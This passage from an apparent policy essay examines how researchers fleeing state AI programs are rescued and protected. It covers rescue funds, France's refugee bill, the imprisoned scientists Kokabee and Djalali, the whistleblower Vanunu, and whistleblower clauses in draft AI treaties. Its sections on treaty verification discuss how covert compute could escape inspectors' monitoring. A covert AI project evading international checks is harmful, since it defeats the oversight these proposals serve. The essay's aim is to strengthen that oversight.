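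The IIE fund doesn't give an acceptance rate, but says it can support only a small proportion of qualified applicants. It had awarded 2,003 fellowships in 24 years, or about 83 a year, when IIE published *Now In Its 24th Year, Scholar Rescue Fund Surpasses 2,000th Fellowship* (2026). That total includes renewals, which made up six of the 17 fellowships the fund awarded between January and mid-April 2026. More than a third of recent applications came from Sudan. Donors have allowed the fund to raise its grant from $25,000 to $30,000 a year. In 2025, 30% of its fellows went to universities in their own region, where living costs are often lower.

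Scholars at Risk assisted more than 500 scholars, apparently in 2025. It arranged 164 visiting positions, plus 51 fellowships under a separate EU scheme for Ukrainians. In an earlier year, it helped 300 people and arranged 171 positions, for which hosts and partners contributed over $8.1 million, or about $47,000 per position. The number of people it helps has grown much faster than the number of ordinary positions it can find them, though it may have counted the two years slightly differently. At that rate, the $5 million that the CIA reportedly gave Shahram Amiri would have paid for roughly 100 positions.

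Scientists in rich countries have begun to compete for some of the same funding and posts. Scholars at Risk's *Attacks on Higher Education Linked to Democratic Decline, Including in the US* (2025) lists the United States with Afghanistan and Serbia among countries whose leaders have cracked down on what students and staff may express. Aix-Marseille University in France made an offer aimed at scientists leaving the United States and received 300 applications within a few weeks (News Tank, 2025). Most applicants had lost grants or feared losing them, which is a hardship but rarely a threat to life.

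France cut its rescue program for endangered researchers just as it started to recruit scientists from abroad. *Sauver une vie pour sauver des idées*, by the program's director, Lohéac, describes PAUSE as a national program that began in January 2017 and is open to researchers from any country and any discipline. The Collège de France runs it. Stand Up for Science (2025), a campaign group, said that PAUSE had lost 60% of its budget. In the same statement, the group complained that the government's new recruitment scheme, Choose France for Science, favoured priority fields and made hosts pay at least half of each contract. By March 2026 that scheme had funded 46 researchers, 41 of them from American institutions, according to The PIE News' *We've lost a generation of scientists* (2026).

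For an AI engineer, though, the recruitment scheme might be the better option. Digital technology is one of its priority fields, and it selects people for their scientific work, so she would not have to prove that she was under threat.

It is much harder to find out what happens to scholars after their funding ends. IIE has presented former fellows from Ethiopia, Belarus and Iran who now work in industry, state government and charities, but it probably chose successful ones to speak. In 2025 Scholars at Risk surveyed more than 300 scholars and people who work with them. According to EURAXESS Bulgaria, the resulting report recommended longer placements and more help with languages and careers. These recommendations suggest that a year or two is often too short. SAFE ends in September 2027 (On the Move, 2025). Its organisers are supposed to recommend a permanent European scheme before then,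 according to EAIE (2025), an association for international education.

The engineers should find permanent work more easily than a historian would, because companies want people who can train models, but they may have more trouble getting the first post.

### An engineer with no recent papers

Suppose the engineer who refused has a doctorate and four papers, all at least five years old because her laboratory publishes nothing. A selection committee can't judge from these whether she is still good at her work, and her old managers are unlikely to vouch for her. Many engineers in private firms have even less evidence of their ability, perhaps a master's degree and code that belongs to the company. The IIE fund would probably turn such a person away. SAFE was more flexible, since 12 of its 56 fellows were doctoral candidates, and a young engineer could have used it to start a doctorate.

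She would also compete with applicants like Ali Muddathir, a horticulturist who received the IIE's 2,000th fellowship. He and his family fled the war in Sudan, where fighting had damaged or destroyed more than 100 higher education institutions, including his. A committee can check that in the news. But she resigned politely and still lives in her flat, so the committee would have only her word that the security services have taken an interest in her.

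The IIE's two-year limit on time abroad would also disqualify her if she left quietly on a work visa and the threats began in her third year away.

Her colleague, the whistleblower, may find universities wary of hosting him once newspapers have published his evidence. A university with a campus in his country, or thousands of fee-paying students from it, risks losing them if it gives him a post. Small institutions with no such ties might be more willing to take him, though they are less likely to have an AI laboratory.

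The scientific community could fix some of this with little effort. A panel of AI researchers could interview an engineer for an afternoon and report on her ability without asking about any secret system, and former colleagues who now live abroad could confirm where she worked. The networks already rely on outside assessments of danger, so adding outside assessments of skill would be a small change.

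### Security checks by the host

Even an excellent candidate may be rejected because of where she has worked. Universities in the United States and Europe increasingly check foreign researchers for links to military or intelligence bodies, and an engineer who left a surveillance laboratory on principle has the same employer on her CV as a colleague who stayed. Explaining why she left might satisfy the university, but it would also create a written record, held by a foreign institution, of a refusal she may have wanted to keep private.

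American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher as an export to the researcher's own country, even if nothing leaves the building, so a university may need a licence to do it. The rule doesn't cover research that the university intends to publish openly, or people who already have asylum or permanent residence. An engineer with asylum could therefore work without a licence on technology that might require one if the same engineer held a visiting scholar's visa.

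She may not get that visa either. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to bodies that support China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use ("military-civil fusion"). That comes close to describing people who work on state AI programs. The proclamation does not affect the right to claim asylum, but she would have to reach the United States first. Britain requires researchers from most countries to get a certificate before working in sensitive fields, including parts of computing.

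Governments have some grounds for this caution. An intelligence service could easily have an agent pose as a conscientious objector to get into a laboratory that works on advanced chips. But such checks can overlook the most important research. Early in the Second World War, the British authorities kept Otto Frisch, whom the Academic Assistance Council had helped, and his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls away from secret work on radar. The two physicists worked on uranium instead, and in March 1940 they showed the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible.

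For most rescued engineers, a post in open research is the practical option, such as testing models that read medical scans. The host would have little to worry about, and the engineer could publish the work. Some specialists would find it a large step down. It might suit an engineer who refused to work on a state program, because her hosts would not ask her to do the same work for them.

### France's "scientific refugee" bill

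None of the networks can give a scientist the right to stay. In April 2025, former French president François Hollande and deputies from several parties tried to address this with a bill. *Proposition de loi visant à créer le statut de réfugié scientifique* (Hollande, Allemand and colleagues, 2025) would give threatened researchers a faster procedure and clear criteria.

Despite its title, the bill would make scientists eligible for subsidiary protection rather than refugee status. EU countries give this protection to people who don't meet the definition of a refugee but face serious harm at home. French law recognises three kinds of harm: the death penalty or execution; torture or inhuman treatment; and, for civilians, a serious and individual threat to life or person. The bill's only article would add a fourth, for scientists and researchers who suffer "a serious and individual violation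 of their academic freedom" through threats, persecution or arbitrary detention. Hollande and colleagues also suggest that the government could create an emergency visa for scientists by regulation, but the bill doesn't create one.

Subsidiary protection would help the engineer who refused because it doesn't require a link to one of the five refugee grounds. She would not have to prove that her government saw her resignation as a political opinion. Losing her job would still not qualify her, but a credible threat might. It would be harder for her to show that academic freedom covers refusing to work on a secret project in a laboratory that has never had academic freedom. The UN committee's view that scientific freedom includes the right to withdraw would support her argument.

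She would also have to count as a researcher. The bill refers to a definition in France's research code and leaves the details to later rules. Hollande and colleagues mention one possible model, an EU directive that defines a researcher as someone who has a doctorate, or a degree that gives access to doctoral study, and has been selected by a research organisation. Many engineers have such a degree, but few of those in trouble at home have already been chosen by a French laboratory, so under this definition most would again have to find a host.

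Hollande presented the idea as a response to scientists "forced into exile" by the Trump administration. The Connexion's *Reaction to François Hollande's call for France to create refugee status* reported some scepticism on his social media. His critics may not have noticed how little the text would do for Americans. For example, a climate scientist in Colorado who has lost her funding but has not been threatened or arbitrarily detained would do better to apply to Choose France for Science.

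The National Assembly sent the bill to its law committee on 17 April 2025. University leaders were still discussing it with politicians that May, according to News Tank, but no later step is known. The bill may also now conflict with the EU's Qualification Regulation, which sets a common definition of serious harm and gives governments less room than the old directive did to add their own categories. France might have to offer the same help through a purely national status instead.

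A separate bill has got further. The French Senate approved it on 11 February 2026, and the text reached the lower house the next day (Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à mieux reconnaître et protéger la liberté académique* (2026)). It contains no provision for refuge, but it would make acting together to obstruct academic freedom by threats punishable by a year in prison and a fine of €15,000. A rescued scientist might be able to use this provision if her government sent men to frighten her out of a French laboratory.

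### Omid Kokabee

Rescue posts cannot help a scientist in prison, and other scientists can do little except protest publicly. The Iranian physicist Omid Kokabee is the closest known case to an engineer who refuses to work on a state AI program. He was studying lasers for a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin when he went home to visit his family, and Iranian officials arrested him as he was leaving in early 2011. In 2012 a court sentenced him to ten years for communicating with a hostile government and taking illegal payments, though Kokabee said the money was an ordinary student stipend.

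In letters from prison, he gave another reason for his arrest. He wrote that officials had asked him several times to work on military projects and that he had always refused. No court examined this claim, and the Iranian authorities never charged him with refusing. If his account is true, his case shows how a government can punish a scientist for refusing without acknowledging the refusal, and how risky it is for someone who refused from abroad to return to visit family.

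Kokabee's colleagues campaigned for him. The American Physical Society gave him its Andrei Sakharov Prize for human rights, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom. In September 2014, eighteen Nobel laureates in physics wrote to Iran's supreme leader. The following month, Iran's Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but his ten-year sentence remained in place.

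He left prison only after he became seriously ill. Surgeons removed a cancerous kidney in April 2016, and the authorities let him out on medical leave in May and paroled him in August. By then he had served more than five years. Iran may have released him because it didn't want a famous prisoner to die in custody, in which case the campaign helped by making him famous. It may equally have released him because he was sick and due for parole.

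### Ahmadreza Djalali

Ahmadreza Djalali has fared much worse, even though more people have campaigned for him. He was a disaster medicine specialist at the Karolinska Institute near Stockholm. Officials arrested him in April 2016 while he was on a trip to attend a workshop at the invitation of the universities of Tehran and Shiraz, according to Iran Human Rights' *Ahmadreza Djalali* (2025). Conference invitations can help scientists escape a government's reach, but evidently they can also expose them to arrest if they return.

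The authorities held Djalali in solitary confinement for three months without a lawyer and tortured him to obtain a false confession, according to Amnesty International Österreich's *Iran*. In October 2017 a court found that he had spied for Israel, which he denies, and sentenced him to death for "corruption on earth". Djalali wrote from prison that Iranian intelligence had asked him in 2014 to spy on European institutions, and that the case against him was revenge for his refusal. As in Kokabee's case, this claim rests mainly on the prisoner's own word.

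Ahmadreza Djalali was still in prison and in danger of execution in August 2026, despite nearly every kind of support that scientists and international bodies can offer. Seventy-five Nobel laureates appealed for him in 2017. The same year, the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a panel of independent experts that examines individual complaints, found that Iran was holding him arbitrarily. Sweden made him a citizen in 2018. Iran's Supreme Court upheld his death sentence that December without letting his lawyers file a defence, and they were still waiting more than three years later for an answer to their May 2022 request for a review, according to Amnesty International UK. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the case of Dr Ahmadreza Djalali in Iran* (2025) called for medical care and a proper defence, and urged Sweden to do more. In April 2026 the International Science Council's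 *A decade of arbitrary detention* (2026) again demanded his release.

In June 2024 Sweden secured the release of two other citizens held in Iran, the EU diplomat Johan Floderus and the businessman Saeed Azizi, but not Djalali. In exchange it freed Hamid Nouri, an Iranian official whom a Swedish court had convicted over mass executions in 1988. Djalali went on hunger strike in protest. Susanne Berger, of the Raoul Wallenberg Centre for Human Rights, calls the exchange a wasted opportunity (Berger (2026), in *Iran*). She points out that before Floderus's arrest the Swedish government had called a swap of Nouri for Djalali legally impossible, and that almost all the Swedes it has brought home in recent years were born in Sweden.

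The Swedish government would dispute that it has neglected Djalali. In *Statement by Maria Malmer Stenergard* (2025), the foreign minister demanded his immediate release and promised that efforts would continue "with full force". According to Berger, officials also maintain that public advocacy rarely works. She thinks their silence has given authoritarian governments room to manoeuvre. She adds that Sweden has never formally recognised Djalali as arbitrarily detained, despite the UN finding, which Iran can take as a sign that Sweden half believes the charges.

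That criticism seems fair. The working group's opinions are not binding, and Iran was never likely to obey this one, but Sweden and its allies could have used it as an agreed basis for acting together.

### How to tell whether a campaign worked

Djalali is still alive. Iran appeared ready to execute him in November 2020 and again in May 2022, but held back both times after protests abroad. Two other Swedish citizens, Habib Chaab and Kourosh Keyvani, received less publicity, and Berger writes that Swedish diplomats took the same quiet approach with them. Iran hanged Chaab in 2023 and executed Keyvani in March 2026. The campaign may have saved Djalali's life, but the charges in the three cases differed, and Amnesty believes that Iran is holding him hostage to free its own officials from foreign courts, which would give it a reason to keep him alive even without a campaign.

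Publicity could even have led his jailers to demand more for his release. If thousands of foreigners plead for a prisoner, his jailers learn that somebody might give something in exchange for his release. The same attention makes killing him more embarrassing, so a campaign may both protect a prisoner's life and lengthen his sentence. Nobody can know how this case would have gone without the campaign, and comparing it with other cases doesn't help much, since people tend to campaign for the prisoners whom governments most want to keep.

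Boycotts raise the same doubts. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, thousands of Western scientists refused to cooperate with the Soviet Union because of its treatment of the physicists Andrei Sakharov and Yuri Orlov and the mathematician Anatoly Shcharansky. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint meetings after the Soviet government banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky in 1980. All three men were free by the end of 1986, but Shcharansky was released in a prisoner exchange, Orlov as part of a deal over an American journalist, and Sakharov after Mikhail Gorbachev had decided to reform the country. The boycott had kept their names before the people who arranged their releases, which may well be why these three were chosen.

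A boycott also harms scientists who have done nothing wrong. Berger thinks Sweden should have considered ending exchange programs for Iranian scholars, among other penalties. That would hurt Iranian universities, but it would also prevent an Iranian engineer from leaving through an exchange before anyone asked her to build a weapon. Boycotting only the laboratory or ministry holding a colleague would do less damage, as long as outsiders can find out which one it is.

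Campaigners can put relatives at risk too. Amnesty's Austrian branch warns people with personal ties to Iran to think before signing its petition for Djalali, because Amnesty sends signatories' names to the head of the Iranian judiciary. Before acting, each engineer should tell friends abroad whether to seek publicity at once or let relatives try a private approach first. If relatives are to go first, the engineer should set an early date after which the friends can speak publicly, because Berger's main lesson from the Swedish cases is that releases usually get harder to win as the years pass.

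## Protection clauses in proposed AI treaties

A treaty could oblige a government to free a scientist, while universities and campaigners can only ask it to. Several researchers have drafted AI treaties that would require governments to protect people who report violations and give them asylum, but none is in force. The drafts borrow from older plans for nuclear disarmament, which were written on the assumption that inspectors would need help from insiders.

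### Citizens as inspectors

The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1946 that citizens, including scientists, should help check whether their own governments were obeying arms treaties, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop. In 1961 he suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars for informants, which the accused government would pay and get back if the accusation proved wrong. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn also wanted the United Nations to reward informants and to give them and their families asylum.

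Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, revived the idea after the Cold War and called it societal verification. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that checks that are 90–95% effective are good enough for most weapons, but that a government hiding even a few nuclear bombs from a disarmed world could blackmail everyone else. He therefore wanted a disarmament treaty to make reporting violations a right and a duty of every citizen. Each member state would have to write this into its own law, so that telling an international agency about a secret weapons plant would no longer be treason.

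Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six countries as evidence that people would report violations. At least half of those interviewed in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Among scientists and engineers, 84% said they would, compared with 69% of other people. But all six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by answering a question about an imaginary treaty. The poll is therefore weak evidence of what an engineer who could go to prison would do.

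The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty, includes protections for people who report violations. Lawyers, scientists and disarmament groups wrote it, and the United Nations circulated it to governments in 2008 at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to a new international agency, even if secrecy laws or an employment contract forbade it. No government could arrest or prosecute people for reporting, and those whose safety was at risk at home would have a right to asylum in every other member state. *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015) describes such reports as one of several sources of information, alongside remote sensors.

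Some of the convention's lesser provisions would help people like the two engineers. Employers could not discriminate against someone who had "opposed any practice as a suspected violation", wording that could cover an engineer who objected to the work but did not report it. A person who confessed to the agency before it heard of the violation from anyone else might escape punishment. A government closing a weapons plant would have to plan for the plant's former staff to find suitable jobs.

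Governments have never negotiated the model convention, but in 2017 they negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) wrote in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* that the talks would have to deal with how to confirm compliance. The Princeton report mentions a proposed "Rotblat clause" on citizen reporting and protection, but the negotiators did not agree to it. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from those talks. If countries without nuclear weapons wouldn't accept such a clause, countries competing to build advanced AI seem even less likely to.

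### Article X of the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published the most complete proposal for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Members would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor large clusters of AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

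Article X would protect anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or one of its members credible information about a violation, such as hidden chips or a prohibited training run. It names employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers. It would also protect relatives and close associates who help the person reporting or are endangered by the report. China detained relatives and associates of the former official Li Chuanliang after he fled.

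Members would have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, blacklisting, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Employers could not use secrecy contracts to stop protected reports. A technical agency would run confidential reporting channels, and members would have to offer whistleblowers and their families "asylum or humanitarian protection", issue them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. A government that mistreated a whistleblower would be violating the agreement, and the coalition could demand more monitoring, make that government give up chips or call for sanctions.

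| | Model Nuclear Weapons Convention | MIRI's Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting a duty? | Yes | No |
| Protection for relatives | None specified | Same as for the whistleblower |
| Help with travel | None specified | Safe-conduct documents and secure transit |
| Anonymous reports | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Individual appeal to the international agency | Yes | No |
| People who object but don't report | Protected from discrimination at work | Not protected |

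An earlier draft treaty, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023, is much vaguer. Its Article VIII provides only for "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers. A government could claim to meet that standard with a hotline and a law against unfair dismissal.

Scher and colleagues added the detailed clauses because the existing system of nuclear inspections does not protect informants whose own governments retaliate. They think the Refugee Convention could provide a framework for asylum but might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to recognise AI whistleblowing as a cause of persecution. Article X could spare whistleblowers the hardest part of an ordinary asylum claim, which is showing that their government is punishing them for a political opinion. They would instead have to show that they had reported a violation. However, the phrase "or humanitarian protection"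 would let a host country offer a weaker status than asylum.

Article X would not protect many people who expose state AI programs. A system that scores residents for detention probably needs far fewer than 10²⁴ calculations to train, and the agreement expressly permits research on specific applications that doesn't make AI more capable in general. An engineer who revealed such a system would not have reported a violation, even if the system had sent many people to camps. The engineer would qualify for protection only if the laboratory had also broken one of the coalition's rules, for example by hiding its chips.

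The agreement could even make it harder for scientists to leave quietly. Under Article IX, governments could monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted research. Rotblat proposed a similar measure in the 1990s, a register of when scientists changed jobs or stopped publishing. An engineer who resigned for reasons of conscience would show up in such monitoring, which her own government might be conducting.

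Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that governments consider treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If governments did so, the exclusion clause might deny refugee status to an engineer who had worked on a secret project before reporting it. Unlike the model convention, Article X includes no leniency for people who confess first.

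Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat in the conference version of their paper, which has the same title, that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* outlines a gradual route to it, beginning with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. None of the stages before the full agreement includes whistleblower protection.

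### Why treaty designers want insiders

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a treaty that restricts research. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to detect covert projects.

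The main studies agree that governments could set up whistleblower programs quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, rates these programs and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to check compliance and again ranks whistleblowers and interviews among the easiest to introduce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), calls whistleblower programs "implementation-ready" but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

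That caution seems right. Scher helped write the MIRI draft and two of these three studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Also, even if a government sets up a reporting office within a year, people may be too afraid to use it.

Baker and colleagues propose a way to make whistleblowing channels safer. Encrypted messages won't protect an engineer if a camera is filming his screen or his employer has tampered with his computer. Under their plan, a government would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long he stayed.

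The inspectors could then show each engineer what his government had declared about his work and ask whether it was true. By noticing an error in the declaration, he might expose a violation he didn't know about. Both sides would agree in advance on what employees could reveal, and employees couldn't hand over models, data or code. A whistleblower who kept to those limits would be much harder to portray as a spy. Baker and colleagues concede that a government could still defeat the scheme by dividing the work so that few people understood it and choosing those few for their loyalty.

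AI may also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Once they can do this research without human experts, a secret project would need computing power but hardly any scientists, and might have nobody on staff to report it.

### Interviews under a treaty

Interviews can get information from people who would never volunteer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit, and several AI proposals would do the same. The proposals differ on where interviews should take place and who else may be present. Scher and Thiergart prefer neutral ground, whereas the MIRI draft would let the scientist's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Scher also considers home-state oversight in his later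 paper.

Home-state oversight would probably ruin the interviews, because a scientist can hardly accuse a government whose officials are listening. The UN's experience in Iraq suggests as much. States have a legitimate concern that foreign inspectors will ask about unrelated military secrets. Baker and colleagues' approach addresses that concern better than oversight does, because the state can help choose the questions without hearing the answers.

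A private interview would still put the engineer who refused in a difficult position. She left the program but decided to keep its secrets, and now an inspector asks her whether the laboratory has undeclared chips. She can either tell the truth and become an informant or lie and help hide the project she left. Because everyone has the same interview, her government couldn't infer much from her attendance, but it might still blame her if inspectors arrived at the laboratory the following week.

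Scher suggests research into better lie detection as an extra check on what officials and researchers say, although he notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing such technology because governments could abuse it. Their objection is convincing, since a laboratory's security officers could use it to identify engineers who had disclosed information.

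### Refusers, outsiders and false reports

Article X protects people in return for information, so it does not protect an engineer who only refuses to work. Rotblat would not have qualified, because he left the bomb project without publicly giving his reasons. The engineer might be covered as a close associate if a colleague reported the laboratory and the police then targeted her, but her safety would depend on the colleague's decision. Treaty designers could fix this by also protecting anyone who declines work they reasonably believe the treaty prohibits. The model convention's ban on discrimination is a start, but its right to asylum covers only people who report.

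A treaty also can't bind a government that hasn't joined it, and the most dangerous program may be in one of those countries. Under Article X, a whistleblower from outside the coalition could still qualify for asylum in a member state if he reported something that posed a serious risk of human extinction. But his own government would not have promised to let him go or to leave his family alone.

Rotblat discussed the problem of states that refuse to join a disarmament treaty, using Iraq under Saddam Hussein as an example. If Iraq refused, other states would treat this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices, where its citizens could report violations. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join.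 That might bring in smaller countries, but it would not solve the problem if the United States or China stayed out. A member can also withdraw with a year's notice, and the withdrawal article has no provision for people who reported on that state while it was a member.

Even a government that has joined the treaty would have to let a citizen who had accused it leave the country. Article X prohibits retaliatory restrictions on movement, which would rule out an exit ban imposed because of a report. But the government could accuse him of embezzlement and claim that the charge was unrelated to the report. A foreign safe-conduct document wouldn't help if the border police ignored it. The article would be stronger if it treated any charge or travel ban within, say, two years of a report as retaliation unless the government could prove otherwise.

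False reports are a problem for both the coalition and honest whistleblowers. Rotblat warned that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports, investigating people who gave their names and punishing deliberate lies. The MIRI draft allows anonymous reports and relies on the information being credible. MIRI's approach is much better for an engineer in a police state, because giving his name could put him in serious danger. Inspectors could check an anonymous report against chip sales or satellite images before acting on it.

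Rewards make screening harder. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rotblat feared that money would encourage false reports, and Baker and colleagues would therefore pay only for allegations that someone else could confirm. The MIRI draft omits payment, and Scher and colleagues note that paying whistleblowers might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Asylum can also tempt people to lie, as it did the Iraqi informant Curveball.

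### One report, step by step

Suppose the agreement is in force and China and the United States are members. The whistleblower's laboratory in China is secretly training a large general-purpose model on 2,000 undeclared chips. He wants inspectors to find the chips, and he wants to move abroad with his wife and daughter.

1. **He reports the chips.** On a routine visit to the inspectors' building, he says that the government's declaration is false. This fails if the laboratory leaves him off the list of visitors or has never let him learn where the chips are. Baker and colleagues reply that colleagues who do attend could report that people were missing.
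2. **The agency protects his name.** Article X requires this, but it also requires the agency to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates". His own government would therefore receive the substance of his report and might work out who had made it. He could instead report directly to another member government, which Article X allows.
3. **The coalition approves an inspection.** Its Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China, has to agree unanimously, so China could block the inspection. An alternative text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article X*, requires only a majority, but that removes the veto only if the council has at least three members.
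4. **Inspectors find the chips.** China must give them access within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site. It would be hard to move 2,000 chips in that time but easy to delete the training records. China also has to approve the inspectors.
5. **The family gets out.** If only a dozen people knew about the site, the inspection makes each of them a suspect. The police may take the family's passports before another country can arrange their journey. The council could punish China for this, but it would again have to agree unanimously, and none of the penalties would get him out of prison.

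If each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time. The third step's chance may be far lower than 80%. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand short-notice inspections that the accused state can't refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

To protect the family, a member state that received his report could instead get all three of them abroad before it requested an inspection. Article X doesn't specify whether whistleblowers should leave before or after one. But their disappearance would warn the laboratory, so the state would have to request the inspection within a day or two, before the staff could move the chips.

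## Why governments protect some scientists and not others

The whistleblower's family in that example can escape only if another government is willing to get them out. That government may decide for reasons that have little to do with how much danger the family is in.

A host government that protects a foreign scientist can learn about the home state's AI program, gain a skilled worker and prestige, and harm a rival. It also takes risks. The home state may retaliate, as China did when it froze political relations with Norway for six years after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize went to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, even though the Norwegian government doesn't choose the winner. The scientist may be a spy. If the scientist leaked secrets, people who leak the host's own secrets may later cite the case in court.

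### Rivals and allies

These incentives differ with the country the scientist comes from and with what the scientist did.

| Scientist | Main gain for the host | Main risk for the host | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes a rival's program | Information, and a public embarrassment for the rival | False information, retaliation | Public welcome |
| Refuses to work for a rival | A skilled worker whom the rival loses | A planted spy | A work visa for the best, after security checks, and little for the rest |
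| Exposes an ally's program | Very little | A quarrel, and a precedent for its own secrets | Refusal on a technicality |
| Refuses to work for an ally | A skilled worker | A small quarrel, if anyone notices | Quiet admission as an ordinary migrant |

Research on refugees in general supports the distinction between rivals and allies. *The Refugee of my Enemy is my Friend* (Jackson and Atkinson, 2019) compared pairs of countries from 1960 to 2006. The chance that a state accepted any refugees from a given country was 6.4%, but rose to 35.2% when the two were ideological rivals, meaning that they disputed whose political, economic or religious system was better. Ideological rivals still accepted more refugees after the study controlled for shared borders, wars and repression, but rivals that competed only over territory or influence did not.

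Jackson and Atkinson argue that governments accept refugees from rival states because a government that calls its rival a tyranny looks foolish if it turns away the victims. In some years between 1988 and 2002, the United States accepted as many as 99% of Cuban asylum seekers, while the rate for Guatemalans and Salvadorans was often below 10%. Abdelaaty (2020), in *Rivalry, Ethnicity, and Asylum Admissions Worldwide*, also finds that states admit refugees from adversaries and are reluctant to accept them from friendly countries.

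Neither study looked at scientists with secrets, and most refugees in this kind of data were fleeing wars. But the findings suggest that an AI race alone won't make a host country generous to the scientists who flee its rival. If two governments compete only over who builds the better system, sheltering the other's engineers doesn't show whose society is better. The United States and China also disagree about how to govern, which gives each a reason to welcome the other's critics.

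An engineer who refused and kept quiet doesn't serve that purpose, and voters may dislike her. In *Geo-Political Rivalry and Anti-Immigrant Sentiment*, Wimmer, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) asked people in 22 democracies to choose between invented applicants for permanent residence. In every country, respondents strongly preferred applicants from non-rival states to those from rivals. The researchers think people see ordinary immigrants as representatives of their governments and refugees as opponents of those governments, though the study didn't test attitudes to refugees. An engineer from a rival state who arrives on a work visa would look like an ordinary immigrant. She could explain why she left, but her government might then punish her parents.

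### Mordechai Vanunu

The case of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona, is the best-documented example of what happens to an ally's whistleblower. He photographed the site, resigned in October 1985 and gave the pictures to *The Sunday Times* in London in September 1986. His evidence suggested that Israel had produced enough plutonium for up to 150 nuclear weapons. While experts were still checking it, an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist lured him to Rome, where other agents drugged and abducted him. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement.

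Well-informed people in Britain and the United States already knew what Vanunu revealed, according to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), an account written for a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons. Israel's allies therefore had little to gain from him.

Israel released Vanunu in April 2004 but barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission. He applied for asylum in Norway, Sweden and Ireland, and all three refused because he had applied from outside their territory. Sweden said the Geneva Conventions laid down this rule. It was partly right, because the Refugee Convention doesn't cover people who are still in their own country, but nothing in the convention stops a government from admitting them.

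Norway's minister responsible for asylum, Erna Solberg, gave the same formal reason. But she also said foreign policy had influenced the decision and that Norway did not intend to invite Vanunu "as an extraordinary measure", according to Ynet News' *Norway rejects Vanunu's asylum request*. Her answer implied that the government could have made an exception but chose not to.

In April 2005 the Norwegian branch of PEN, the writers' organisation, tried another route by nominating Vanunu for a post in Kristiansand, a city that hosts persecuted authors. The city welcomed him, but the immigration directorate declined to decide on his application because Israel would not let him leave. PEN's president objected that the right to leave one's country was part of Norwegian law (Norwegian PEN's *Is the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration (UDI) breaking Norwegian law?* (2006)).

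In April 2008, Norwegian media reported that Vanunu had qualified for asylum in 2004 and that Solberg had turned him down to avoid offending Israel and the United States. The immigration agency would not comment, according to SpaceWar's *Israeli nuclear whistleblower still wants asylum in Norway* (2008). Other reports said Solberg had overruled the immigration authority. Norway also had an awkward connection to the case. It had sold Israel heavy water, which is used in some reactors, on a promise of peaceful use, and Israel used it to make plutonium, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Norway*.

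Norwegian rules let the ministry instruct the immigration appeals board in individual cases only if they concerned national security or foreign policy (UNE (2004)). In a later instruction, the Norwegian government (2014) interpreted foreign policy to include any case that may provoke a reaction from another state, but it also stressed that international law doesn't treat a grant of asylum as an unfriendly act. The justice ministry still has separate instructions for cases that involve fundamental national interests (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet (2026)).

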